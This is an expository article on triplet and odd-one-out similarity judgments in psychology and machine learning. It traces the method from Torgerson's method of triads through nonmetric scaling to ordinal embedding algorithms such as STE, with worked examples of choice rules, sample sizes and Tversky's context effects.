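# Odd-one-out and other triplet similarity judgments in cognitive science and machine-learning evaluation

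## What a triplet judgment is and how it becomes a similarity score

A triplet judgment is a person's answer when shown three items together and asked either which is least like the other two or which of two is more like the third. Psychologists have collected these judgments since the 1930s to map which things people see as similar. Machine-learning researchers now use them too, mostly to test whether a model groups things the way people do, and more recently to train models and to judge the images and text that models produce. Each judgment takes a few seconds, but turning thousands of them into a score for how similar two things are requires assumptions that affect what the score means.

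*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022), a method for converting triplet answers into numerical descriptions of objects, illustrates the task with photographs of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The participant decides which of the three possible pairs is most alike, which leaves the third item as the odd one out. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be more alike than either is to the flamingo. A single answer doesn't show the reason for the choice, though perhaps the person noticed that suits and cars are both manufactured. It also doesn't show how alike the two seemed, since a suit and a car may have little in common and still be the most similar pair. There is no correct answer, and another participant may well pair the suit with the flamingo.

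### Why compare instead of rate

A more direct experiment would show two items and ask for a similarity rating, say from 1 to 9. But people use rating scales differently, so one person's 6 may be another's 4. A 6 for suit and car also depends on what else the rater has seen or expects to see, and the step from 6 to 7 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, trace the general problem to the psychologist Roger Shepard, who pointed out that an unknown "response transformation" may stand between what people perceive and the number they report.

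Comparisons avoid much of the problem that people use rating scales differently. Even if each person's private scale stretches or squeezes similarity, the order of two similarities stays the same as long as the scale always rises with similarity, and so does the person's answer. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) add in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that a person can choose the closest pair without conscious access to the degree of similarity.

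The measured benefit of triplet questions is smaller than one might expect from this argument. In *Learning Perceptual Kernels for Visualization Design*, Demiralp, Bernstein and Heer (2014) paid 600 online workers to judge small sets of shapes, colors and sizes, using ratings, two kinds of triplet question, or free arrangement on a screen. For sets that varied in one attribute, the distances estimated from triplet questions varied least between people, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for five-point ratings and 0.04 for nine-point ratings. But the rating sessions were much shorter, because a set of items contains far fewer pairs than triplets, and the similarity maps from ratings were close to those from triplets.

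In *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments* (Li, Malave and colleagues, 2016), 88 people rated every pair and judged every triplet of seven faces, four times each. Triplet answers were better at predicting the same person's further answers, while the two methods did about equally well at predicting other people's. The second result is only weak evidence against the argument about private scales, because the analysis had already removed any difference in how people used the rating scale. To make the data comparable, Li and colleagues converted each person's ratings into triplet choices by taking the highest-rated of the three pairs in each triplet, which depends only on the order of that person's ratings.

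Both studies also showed participants the whole set of items in advance, and Demiralp and colleagues let raters revise earlier ratings. This help gives ratings something like a fixed unit, but it is practical only for small sets such as ten shapes. The case for comparison is strongest with sets of a thousand objects, where such help is not feasible. How the various similarity tasks relate is still poorly understood. *What does perceived similarity measure?*, a conference abstract from researchers in Giessen and Leipzig, set out to compare eight of them because little was known about whether they measure the same thing.

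### The two forms of the question

In an odd-one-out judgment, a person chooses which of three items is least like the other two, so a random guess has a one in three chance of matching their choice. In an anchored triplet judgment, the experimenter picks one item as the reference and the person chooses which of the other two is more like it, which raises the chance of a match to one in two. A model that matches people's choices on 55 percent of trials is therefore well above chance on odd-one-out judgments but barely above chance on anchored ones.

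The two forms also yield different information. Write s_ij for the similarity of items i and j. Choosing k as the odd one out implies that

s_ij > s_ik and s_ij > s_jk,

which, as Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, point out, amounts to two anchored comparisons. An anchored judgment with i as the reference and j as the answer gives only one, s_ij > s_ik.

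An odd-one-out answer gives more information than an anchored one, but it doesn't show which of the two remaining items is closer to the odd one. Demiralp and colleagues give an example with three items whose distances are 0.1 between A and B, 0.8 between A and C, and 0.9 between B and C. Anyone asked for the odd one out should pick C, but that answer doesn't show that A is closer to C than B is. An anchored question with C as the reference tests this directly. This limitation appeared in their data when the stimuli varied in both shape and color. Odd-one-out answers produced clusters by shape alone, whereas every other method, including anchored triplets, captured both attributes.

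Anchored questions can reveal an inconsistency that odd-one-out questions hide. Suppose a person picks y over z as closer to x, then z over x as closer to y, then x over y as closer to z. If similarity is the same in both directions, these answers can't all be right, because they imply that x and y are more alike than x and z, that x and z are more alike than y and z, and that y and z are more alike than x and y. Victor and colleagues use such cycles to test whether people treat the reference and the comparison items alike. Odd-one-out questions assume this symmetry, because each answer selects a pair in which neither item is the reference.

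Demiralp and colleagues recommend the anchored form where time and money allow. In the supplement to *VICE*, Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues lean toward the form without a reference item. They speculate that a reference leads people to focus on its most prominent feature and judge only which candidate has more of it. Without a reference, people must compare all three pairs, and they are less likely to find a single feature that works for all of them. The visualization study by Demiralp and colleagues cannot settle the question, because its shapes and colors varied in one or two simple attributes, while photographs of everyday objects differ in dozens.

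### From answers to a score

Researchers score the similarity of two items by measuring how often people keep them together. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines the perceived similarity of two images as the probability that people choose them as belonging together as the third image varies. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) estimates it by dividing the number of triplets in which people grouped the two items by the number in which both appeared. If suit and car appear with 20 different third items and people keep them together 9 times, the score is 0.45. Each answer keeps one of three pairs together, so the average score is one third when all pairs appear equally often. In that case, a score of 0.45 means that people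 judge suit and car to be somewhat more alike than a typical pair in the collection.

Averaging over third items matters because the third item can change how similar a pair seems. *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia*, a study of a dementia that erodes word meaning, gives the example of cow and dolphin, which seem like an obvious pair when the third word is music but a poor one when it is calf. A score based on either triplet alone would mostly reflect the third word, so the researchers chose 192 triplets in which all but three pairs appeared more than once.

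Going in the other direction, from similarities to answers, requires a choice rule, a formula that turns the three pairwise similarities into the probability of each answer. Zheng and colleagues use

P(k is odd) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)],

where exp is the exponential function. An item becomes more likely to be the odd one out as the other two become more alike. For a worked case, let the similarity be 2 for suit and car, 1 for suit and flamingo, and 0 for flamingo and car. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives these probabilities:

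| Odd one out | Pair kept together | Similarity of that pair | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | Suit and car | 2 | 0.665 |
| Car | Suit and flamingo | 1 | 0.245 |
| Suit | Flamingo and car | 0 | 0.090 |

The similarities in this formula are strengths on an open-ended scale. Only the differences between them affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 would raise the first probability to 0.867, since larger differences mean more predictable choices.

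The rule also shows why a pair's score depends on the third items shown with it. Suppose cow and dolphin have a fixed similarity of 2. If the third item is music, which has a similarity of 0 to both, people keep cow and dolphin together with probability 0.79. If it is calf, which has a similarity of 3 to cow and 1 to dolphin, the probability falls to 0.24, although the similarity between cow and dolphin is still 2. A collection full of farm animals would therefore lower the pair's score even if everyone found the two as similar as before. The formula assumes, but does not test, that the third item leaves unchanged how similar the two seem.

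Because the data combine answers from thousands of participants, Zheng and colleagues further simplified the rule by not distinguishing between a person who would answer differently on another day and two people who consistently disagree. A predicted probability of 0.665 could describe a population in which everyone wavers, or one in which two thirds of people always pick the flamingo.

### How a model makes the choice

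Researchers can get an odd-one-out choice from a model such as an image classifier without giving it the question. The model encodes each item as a list of numbers, called the item's representation. Researchers compute the similarity of each pair of items from these lists, find the most similar pair, and record the remaining item as the model's odd one out. For example, the layer that Mahner and colleagues used from VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier, represents each image with 4,096 numbers.

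There are two common ways to compute the similarity. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both lists (the length being the square root of the sum of squared entries), so that only their direction matters. The two can disagree. Take three items with invented two-number representations, A = (1, 0), B = (4, 1) and C = (3, 4):

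| Pair | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.97 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 16 | 0.78 |

B and C are the closest pair by dot product, which makes A the odd one out, but A and B are the closest by cosine, which makes C the odd one out. The model's choice therefore depends partly on which measure the researcher uses. Mahner and colleagues used dot products. Muttenthaler and colleagues used cosine to compare vision networks with people, having found that it nearly always matched human choices at least as well as the dot product did. The procedure is shorter for anchored questions. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares language models with human judgments of words, counts the term with the larger cosine similarity to the reference as the model's choice.

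A model's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the recorded human choice. When people disagree about a triplet, no predictor can match every answer. The noise ceiling estimates the highest accuracy any predictor could reach given this disagreement. For THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, it is about 67 percent.

### The number of possible triplets

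A collection of n items contains n(n−1)(n−2)/6 different triplets. There are n ways to pick the first item, n−1 to pick the second and n−2 to pick the third, and the same three items can be picked in six orders. There are three times as many anchored questions as triplets, because any of the three items can be the reference.

The number of possible triplets grows roughly with the cube of the number of objects, n. Zheng and colleagues could collect answers to every triplet of 48 objects because there are only 17,296. For 1,854 objects, there are about 1.06 billion. Odd-one-out judgments on the single-attribute sets of Demiralp and colleagues took an average of 3.2 seconds each. At that rate, one person working without a break would need 107 years to judge every triplet of the 1,854 objects once.

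Researchers therefore test only a sample of the possible triplets. The same 1,854 objects form only 1.7 million pairs, and each trial provides information about three of them. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes a sampling scheme that covered all pairs about equally, with an average of 7.99 trials per pair. A score based on about eight trials is coarse, since one different answer changes it by about an eighth.

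The method needs only a small fraction of the possible questions because similarities constrain one another. If a cow is much like a calf, and a calf is much like a lamb, then the cow and the lamb cannot be very different. Haghiri and colleagues estimate that placing n items in a space of d dimensions takes on the order of n·d·log₂(n) anchored questions. For 50 items in two dimensions, that is about 570 of the 58,800 possible questions.

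Zheng and colleagues tested how far this carries over to everyday objects. Their 1.45 million judgments covered about one triplet in 730. They refitted their model without any triplet that contained two of the 48 fully sampled objects, so it had no direct evidence about any pair among them. The similarity scores it predicted for those pairs still correlated at 0.90 with the scores computed from people's answers. For single triplets of the same 48 objects, it predicted the human choice 59 percent of the time. Individual answers are noisy, and the objects all came from dissimilar categories, so few pairs were obvious. A model fitted to a sparse sample can estimate a pair's average similarity across many third items much better than it can predict a person's choice on a single trial.

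## The method of triads and the algorithms that succeeded it

Early users of triplet judgments showed people every triplet or a carefully planned list, and needed many answers to each question, because they could not work from a sparse random sample. The first complete procedure, from 1952, needed the proportion of people giving each answer. The methods of the 1960s needed only a ranking of all pairs by similarity, and current algorithms can use any large enough set of single answers.

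### The first triads

The American psychologist Marion Richardson presented the "method of triadic combinations" at a meeting of the American Psychological Association in September 1938. A person looked at three items and named the most similar and least similar pairs. These two answers rank all three pairs, so they provide one more comparison than an odd-one-out judgment. Also in 1938, Gale Young and Alston Householder published a procedure for calculating the positions of points from the distances between them. Davison's *Introduction to Multidimensional Scaling and Its Applications* traces multidimensional scaling, the family of methods that turn similarities into maps, to these two papers.

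One of the first applications was to international politics. For *Studies in Measurement of the Relations Among Sovereign States*, Klingberg (1941) sent questionnaires to students of international affairs over several years. In January 1937 they judged the probability of war between 88 pairs of states. In November 1938 they judged the relative friendliness of the Great Powers by triadic combinations, and between 1939 and 1941 they ranked the powers instead. Klingberg used the triads and rankings to place the Great Powers in a space where friendly states lay close together. The answers were highly reliable, but they recorded the respondents' perceptions of these relations, which could be wrong even when the respondents agreed.

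Warren Torgerson, then a doctoral student at Princeton, wanted a method for cases where nobody knows in advance which attributes matter. Torgerson (1950), in *Multidimensional Scaling of Color in Normal and Color-Defective Subjects*, pointed out that the traditional methods of measuring perception take the dimensions as given and treat each one separately. They can produce separate scales of brightness and saturation, but they can't show how a step in brightness compares with a step in saturation. With triads, subjects judge only overall similarity, so the dimensions can be derived from their judgments.

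Torgerson (1951), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Multidimensional Scaling*, tested whether the method recovers the right dimensions by using stimuli whose dimensions were already known. Triads of stimuli that varied in one attribute gave a highly consistent scale. For colors that varied in two attributes, the recovered dimensions agreed very well with those of the Munsell system, a standard catalog that arranges colors by hue, brightness and saturation.

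### Torgerson's procedure

Torgerson used anchored questions. In the complete method of triads, every item serves as the reference for every pair of the others, so nine colors require 252 questions. Torgerson's *Multidimensional Scaling* (1952) divides the analysis of the answers into three steps.

The first step converts proportions into differences between distances. If nearly everyone finds k closer to i than to j, the two distances must differ a lot compared with the variation in people's judgments. If the answers split evenly, the distances must be about equal. Assuming that this variation follows a normal distribution,

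x_k,ij = Φ⁻¹(p_k,ij) ≈ h_kj − h_ki.

Here p_k,ij is the proportion of answers that put k closer to i than to j, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Torgerson calls the h values comparative distances. Because the answers contain some error, no set of h values matches every x exactly, so the procedure uses the set with the smallest sum of squared differences.

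Three invented items, A, B and C, are enough to follow the arithmetic:

| Reference | Answer counted | Proportion | Standard deviations | After least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B is closer than C | 0.982 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| B | A is closer than C | 0.816 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| C | B is closer than A | 0.816 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The first row estimates how much longer AC is than AB, the second how much longer BC is than AB, and the third how much longer AC is than BC. The last two estimates should add up to the first, but 0.9 and 0.9 make 1.8 rather than 2.1. Least squares spreads the gap of 0.3 evenly over the three estimates. Setting the average distance to zero then gives comparative distances of −1 for AB, 0 for BC and 1 for AC.

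A distance can't be negative, so the second step adds a constant c to all three. The answers don't directly indicate how large c should be, since they concern only differences, but c determines the shape of the map. With c = 4 the distances are 3, 4 and 5, the sides of a right triangle. With c = 2 they are 1, 2 and 3, so the items lie on a straight line. With c = 1.5 they are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and no map can show them, because going from A to C by way of B would be shorter than going directly.

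The third step turns distances into coordinates. Young and Householder's procedure takes one item as the origin, 0, and computes for every two items i and j

b_ij = ½(d_0i² + d_0j² − d_ij²).

This quantity, the scalar product, combines the distances of i and j from the origin with the angle between them. If c = 4 and B is the origin, the scalar product of A with itself is 9, that of C with itself is 16, and that of A with C is ½(9 + 16 − 25) = 0. A scalar product of zero means the angle at B is a right angle, so B can go at (0, 0), A at (3, 0) and C at (0, 4).

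With real answers, any error in the distances to the chosen origin would affect the whole map. Torgerson's extension of the procedure therefore measures from the center of all the items:

b_ij = −½(d_ij² − m_i − m_j + m),

where m_i and m_j are the average squared distances from i and j to all items, including themselves, and m is the average over the whole table. A standard matrix calculation then splits the table of b values into dimensions, each with a number, its eigenvalue, that measures how far the items spread along it. A few large eigenvalues and many near zero suggest that a few dimensions are enough. A negative eigenvalue, which the impossible distances from c = 1.5 would produce, has no geometric meaning.

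Choosing the constant was the hard part. Cooper (1972), in *A new solution to the additive constant problem in metric multidimensional scaling*, explains that the original aim was to find the constant that gives the fewest dimensions, but nobody had found a way to do so. A 1956 method made the leftover eigenvalues average zero, but it often left large negative ones, sometimes larger in magnitude than the eigenvalue of a dimension the researcher wanted to interpret. Cooper instead fitted the constant and the coordinates together, for a fixed number of dimensions, by minimizing the squared mismatch between the map and the comparative distances.

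Cooper tried this on Torgerson's judgments of nine red Munsell colors that differed only in brightness and saturation. The measure of fit was 1 − G_t/G_0, where G_t is the total squared mismatch with t dimensions and G_0 is the mismatch when all items are at a single point. One dimension gave a fit of 0.44, two gave 0.98 and three gave 0.99. The judgments thus needed only two dimensions, although no question had mentioned brightness or saturation. After Cooper rotated and rescaled the map to best match the Munsell grid, positions along each dimension correlated at 0.99 with the catalog's values. But people had consistently judged differences in saturation to be smaller than the catalog implies, and differences in brightness to be larger. Correlations don't reveal this kind of error because stretching an axis doesn't change them.

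### Kinship terms and balanced designs

Anthropologists took up triads in the 1960s to study how people in a culture organize the words of their language. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade (1964), in *Cognitive Aspects of English Kin Terms*, showed American high-school students three kinship terms at a time and asked which differed most in meaning from the other two. The answers helped them choose between rival accounts of how English speakers distinguish relatives, for example by generation. Triads suited fieldwork because an interviewer can read three words aloud to someone who has never used a rating scale.

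An interview can include only a few dozen triads, but 21 items form 1,330. Michael Burton and Sara Nerlove's *Balanced Designs for Triads Tests* (1976) addressed this problem with shorter lists in which every pair of items appears equally often. The 21 items form only 210 pairs, and each triad shows three of them, so a well-chosen list of 70 triads can show every pair exactly once.

Bonnardel, Beniwal and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual color spacing derived from Maximum Likelihood Multidimensional Scaling*, used such a list with 77 design students in India, who picked the odd one out of three color samples. The 70 triads took 15 to 20 minutes. At that pace, all 1,330 triads would have taken each student about five to six hours.

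Bonnardel and colleagues call the usual way of scoring pairs "vote counting." When each pair appears in only one triad, the effect of the third item doesn't average out. Two fairly different colors will score close to 1 if the third color comes from the opposite side of the color circle. Adding more participants doesn't help, because everyone sees the pair with the same third color.

To fix this, they skipped the pair scores and looked directly for the map that makes the recorded answers most probable. An easy triad then has little influence, since almost any reasonable map predicts its answer. The resulting maps closely matched the positions of the samples in CIELAB, a system that computes color differences from physical measurements. The mismatch was 0.0094 for the strong colors and 0.0096 for the pale ones, on a measure where 0 means identical shapes.

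Seventy triads were enough to put the colors in nearly the right order around the circle, but not to measure reliably how far apart neighboring colors were. The distances between neighbors correlated with the CIELAB distances at 0.67 for the pale set but only at 0.40 for the strong set, and with 21 colors the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

### Using only the order of the distances

Torgerson's calculation treats comparative distances as measurements, so a gap of 2 has to be twice a gap of 1. Roger Shepard (1962) and the statistician Joseph Kruskal (1964) dropped this requirement in what they called nonmetric scaling. As Davison explains, the algorithm estimates the function that links the data to the distances, and this function only has to keep the pairs in order.

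Kruskal's version looks for the map with the lowest stress,

stress = Σ(d_ij − g(δ_ij))² / Σ d_ij²,

where d_ij is the distance on the map, δ_ij is the dissimilarity in the data, and g is any function that never decreases. (Kruskal also took the square root, which doesn't change which map is best.) The algorithm alternates between two steps. Holding the points still, it finds the best g, and then, holding g still, it moves the points to reduce the stress.

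Suppose three pairs, listed from most to least similar in the data, have distances of 1.0, 2.4 and 2.0 on the current map. The last two are in the wrong order. The best-fitting function that never decreases replaces both with their average, 2.2, so the numerator is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the stress is 0.08/10.76, or about 0.007. The next step moves the points to bring these two distances closer to 2.2.

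A ranking of distances can produce a map with meaningful distances if there are enough items, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of coordinates. Fifty items in two dimensions have 100 coordinates and 1,225 distances, and few arrangements put so many distances in the right order. Three items are too few, because points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same order of distances as points at 0, 1 and 10. Cooper therefore defended the older approach for small sets, where a ranking leaves more room for distortion. Davison notes that Torgerson's method also does about as well as the nonmetric programs, with less computation, when the data are proportional to distance, apart from an added constant.

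Nonmetric scaling in this form still needs a ranking of all pairs, and triplets are an inefficient way to get one. Haghiri and colleagues estimate that sorting the 1,225 pairs of 50 items would take about 12,570 comparisons. That figure is optimistic for triplets, because a full ranking has to compare pairs with no item in common, such as A–B with C–D, and no triplet question does that directly.

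### From single answers to a map

Ordinal embedding removes the need for a full ranking. It takes a list of triplet answers and looks for an arrangement of points that satisfies as many of them as possible. If someone judged i to be more like j than like k, then i should lie closer to j than to k. The number of satisfied answers is hard to optimize directly, because most small movements of a point leave that number unchanged. The algorithms therefore use a choice rule that gives each answer a probability, and they move the points to make the whole list as probable as possible.

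Omer Tamuz and colleagues (2011) proposed one such rule in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*. The probability of judging i to be more like j than like k is

P = (μ + d_ik²) / (2μ + d_ij² + d_ik²),

where μ is a small positive constant that keeps the probability below 1 even when i and j sit at the same point. Laurens van der Maaten and Kilian Weinberger (2012) used exponentials instead, in stochastic triplet embedding (STE):

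P = exp(−d_ij²) / [exp(−d_ij²) + exp(−d_ik²)].

The two rules make different assumptions about which questions people find hard. The table gives the probability of choosing the nearer item, with μ = 1:

| Distance to nearer item | Distance to farther item | Crowd kernel | STE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.999 |

Moving both items away from the reference makes the question harder under the crowd kernel and easier under STE. The crowd kernel seems to match experience better, at least for color. Bonnardel and colleagues cite an observation that people can't easily compare the sizes of large color differences, because colors such as red and green are "entirely different".

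STE also reacts more strongly to an unexpected answer. If someone picks the item at distance 4 over the item at distance 3, STE gives that answer a probability of 0.0009, and the crowd kernel gives it 0.37. A single careless click can therefore pull an STE map out of shape. Van der Maaten and Weinberger offered a more tolerant version, t-STE, which replaces exp(−d²) with

(1 + d²/α)^(−(α+1)/2).

Haghiri and colleagues set α to 1 in their simulations. The expression then becomes 1/(1 + d²), and t-STE's choice rule is identical to the crowd kernel's with μ = 1.

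Sliding, rotating or reflecting a map changes none of its distances, and so none of the answers it predicts. Collecting more answers therefore cannot determine the map's position or orientation, and its horizontal and vertical axes need not correspond to anything people attend to. Researchers who want dimensions they can name have to add constraints. SPoSE and VICE, for example, allow no negative coordinates and favor zeros.

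The order of the distances also leaves the size of the map undetermined, since doubling every distance preserves the order. STE fixes a size because larger distances in its model imply more predictable choices, so the size reflects how consistently people answered. If two groups saw the same differences between colors but one paid less attention, that group would get a smaller map.

### How many judgments a map needs

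Haghiri and colleagues took their rule of n·d·log₂(n) anchored questions from a theoretical result by Lalit Jain and colleagues (2016). A rough argument makes the rule plausible. A map of n items in d dimensions has n·d coordinates. Finding an item's place in an ordered list of n by repeated halving takes about log₂(n) yes-or-no questions. An anchored question also has two possible answers, so each coordinate might need about log₂(n) of them.

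Researchers who gave the triplet task to 77 language models applied the rule to 128 items in 30 dimensions. Since log₂(128) is 7, the calculation is

128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880 judgments,

or about 2.6 percent of the 1,024,128 possible anchored questions. The result says only how the required number grows, up to an unknown multiplier. With natural logarithms, which are equally consistent with the theory, the same calculation gives about 18,600. Haghiri and colleagues suggest starting with one or two times n·d·log₂(n) and collecting more if the predictions keep improving.

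Tamuz and colleagues designed their method to pick each new triplet for the information it would add. Haghiri and colleagues report that their group tried many such strategies over the years, including choosing triplets by difficulty, but that random selection always gave lower error. Random selection also lets a pair appear with different third items, which avoids the weakness of a fixed balanced list.

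### Tests on perceptual scales

Haghiri and colleagues tested ordinal embedding as a way to estimate how a perceived quantity changes with a physical one, a traditional problem in the study of perception. The established method was maximum likelihood difference scaling (MLDS), which assigns each stimulus a single number, ψ. MLDS assumes that a person compares |ψ_i − ψ_j| with |ψ_j − ψ_k|, subject to normally distributed noise, and that the perceived quantity always rises with the physical one.

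In simulations, the researchers chose a true curve, generated noisy answers from it, and checked whether each method recovered it. MLDS can only produce rising curves. When the true curve was S-shaped and always rose, this constraint made up for scarce data, so MLDS was more accurate, though its lead nearly disappeared with more triplets. When the true curve rose and then fell, STE found the right shape but MLDS was far off, an error that more data can't correct.

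A third simulation used 14 colors arranged roughly in a circle, which no single scale can represent. The embedding methods had clearly lower error than nonmetric scaling, even with half as many triplets or fewer. The comparison may have favored them, however, because nonmetric scaling received distances computed from one noisy set of positions. If the simulated observer's noise changed from question to question, the triplet methods could average it out, but nonmetric scaling could not. The researchers also gave every method except MLDS the correct number of dimensions, which nobody knows in a real experiment.

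Haghiri and colleagues then tested the methods on human answers from an existing experiment, in which eight people had judged dotted surfaces tilted by 0 to 70 degrees in steps of 10, giving 420 or 840 answers each. MLDS and the embedding methods did about equally well at predicting answers that had not been used to fit them. For two people, t-STE produced curves that did not always rise with the tilt. Haghiri and colleagues mention this as a pattern that MLDS would have missed, but it may result from the experiment's design. The experimenters had assumed a rising curve, so they used only the middle of three tilts as the reference. They therefore never asked whether a flat surface looked more like one tilted by 10 degrees or one tilted by 70, and the answer could have ruled out a curve that reverses direction.

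The most demanding test used 100 distorted versions of a landscape photograph, made by varying three settings of an image-processing program. The rule gives about 2,000 questions for 100 items in three dimensions, and each of three participants answered 6,000. The best method, t-STE, mispredicted about 15 percent of new answers, and MLDS more than 25 percent. Adding a second dimension clearly helped, but adding more mostly did not, even though the images varied in three settings.

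To judge whether 15 percent was a good result, Haghiri and colleagues asked each participant about the same 2,000 triplets three times. Between 9.2 and 11 percent of the triplets received inconsistent answers. They concluded that an error of at least 10 percent was unavoidable and that t-STE was close to that limit.

The repeated answers suggest a lower limit. If a person gives the less usual answer to a triplet with probability q, which is at most one half, the best possible predictor is wrong with probability q, and three independent answers are inconsistent with probability 3q(1−q). Because q is at most 2q(1−q), the unavoidable error is at most two thirds of the inconsistency rate, or about 6 to 7 percent here. The true limit could be somewhat higher if participants remembered some of their earlier answers. Still, t-STE made about twice as many errors as the participants' inconsistency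 accounts for, so either it needed more answers or this kind of map doesn't fully describe how they compared the images.

### What goes wrong in practice

Künstle (2024) writes in the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning for Psychophysical Scaling with Ordinal Comparisons* that these methods are difficult to apply correctly, even for experts. One obstacle was software, and the thesis presents cblearn, a free Python toolbox that brings the main algorithms together. A single run of an algorithm can also stop at a map that no small change improves, even though a quite different arrangement would fit better. Haghiri and colleagues started each algorithm from ten random arrangements and kept the map that contradicted the fewest answers.

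The number of dimensions is a more serious problem, because the researcher has to choose it and the conclusions often depend on that choice. Adding dimensions always allows a closer fit to the answers already collected, and a map with as many dimensions as items can reproduce any consistent set of answers perfectly. Researchers usually guard against this by holding back some answers and checking how well the map predicts them. But an extra dimension often improves the predictions only slightly, and the size of the improvement depends on which answers were held back. Künstle introduced a statistical test that accepts another dimension only if it makes predictions reliably more accurate. When answers are few or noisy, a dimension that people do use can fail the test, so the result is best read as a minimum.

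A finished map also doesn't show how much its points would move if the experimenter repeated the study. Haghiri and colleagues listed the lack of confidence intervals as an open problem in 2019. Künstle's thesis proposes ways to estimate this uncertainty, such as refitting the map to resampled answers and checking which features remain. Such a check might show whether the two curves that doubled back in the tilt experiment were more than noise.

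Every method from Torgerson's to t-STE represents items as points on a map, so the distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that people's similarity judgments often lack this symmetry, which is a problem with using a map at all and one that resampling can't detect.

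## How the third item and the instructions change the answer

A map gives every pair of items one fixed distance. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that people compare things like countries and faces by their features, and that the weight of a feature can change. The similarity of two items may then depend on which one comes first, what else is in view, and how the experimenter words the question. The last two possibilities apply to every triplet experiment.

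### Similarity as a balance of features

Tversky's formula, the contrast model, is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A).

A and B are the sets of features that people associate with items a and b. The first term measures the features the two share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent the features are, and the weights θ, α and β depend on the task.

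S(a, b) and S(b, a) can differ if α and β differ. Tversky proposed that people judging how similar a is to b concentrate on a, so the features that only a has count more than those that only b has, and α is larger than β. Tversky and Gati, in *Studies of Similarity* (1978), give the example of a toy train, which has few features that a real train lacks, and a real train, which has many that the toy lacks. Suppose the shared features add up to 5, the features only the toy has to 1, and the features only the real train has to 4, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of the toy to the real train is then 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4, and the similarity of the real train to the toy is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 1.6.

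To test this, Tversky and Itamar Gati put together 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 20, with each group seeing a given pair in only one order. Ratings were higher when the more prominent country came second, but only by 0.42 points on average, and a few pairs showed the opposite effect.

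A study of letters found a similar result without using ratings. People saw two letters for about a millisecond each and reported whether they were the same. One letter, the standard, stayed fixed throughout a block of trials. When the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1 percent of the time, compared with 12.4 percent when the other letter contained the standard.

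An odd-one-out question has no direction, so the contrast model sets α equal to β and predicts symmetry. An anchored question is directional because it asks how similar each candidate is to the reference. Features that only the candidate has should then reduce similarity more than features that only the reference has, so swapping the two could change the answer.

### Austria with Poland or Norway

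In Tversky's best-known test of context, students chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. One group of 35 chose among Sweden, Poland and Hungary, and another group of 35 chose among Sweden, Norway and Hungary. Apart from showing four countries instead of three, this was an anchored triplet question.

| Country chosen as most similar to Austria | Poland in the set | Norway in the set |
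|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 49% | 14% |
| Hungary | 36% | 60% |
| Poland or Norway | 15% | 26% |

Replacing one country reversed the order of the other two. Tversky attributed this to how people group the items. When other students sorted the four countries into two pairs, 60 percent put Austria with Sweden if the set included Poland, and 96 percent put Austria with Hungary if it included Norway instead. According to Tversky's "diagnosticity" principle, the features people use to group items gain weight, so items that share those features are judged more similar.

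Austria was an extreme case. The average shift over 20 such sets of countries was 9 percentage points. When Tversky and Gati had two groups of 33 students rank the candidates instead, Sweden's share of first places in the Austria sets differed between the groups by only 3.0 points, or one student, while Hungary's differed by 15.2 points.

### Two kinds of context effect

A third item can change an answer in two ways. It may be more similar to one of the other two items than they are to each other, as when calf is paired with cow and dolphin is left out. The standard choice rule accounts for this. The third item might also change which features people consider, and so raise or lower the similarity of the same pair. The standard rule cannot account for this because it gives each pair a single similarity across all triplets.

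For *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025), Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues collected 1.87 million anchored judgments of photographs of materials. People matched chrome with moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. Schmidt and colleagues write that the unchosen image highlights the properties shared by the other two. Paper might draw attention to the hardness and gloss that chrome and moonstone share, while tin might draw attention to metal, which chrome is and moonstone isn't. But these choices don't show that the third image changed how similar chrome and moonstone seemed. People would make the same choices if that similarity stayed the same and tin simply seemed more like chrome than moonstone did.

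The odds of each choice could distinguish these explanations. Suppose that, with chrome as the reference, a person picks moonstone over paper at odds of 4 to 1, and tin over moonstone at 9 to 1. If the similarities are fixed, these odds multiply under the standard rule, so the person should pick tin over paper at 36 to 1, or 97 percent of the time. A measured 80 percent would suggest that a similarity had changed between questions, or that the exponential formula was wrong. The test requires many answers from each person, because pooling answers from people who see different similarities can also produce odds that don't multiply.

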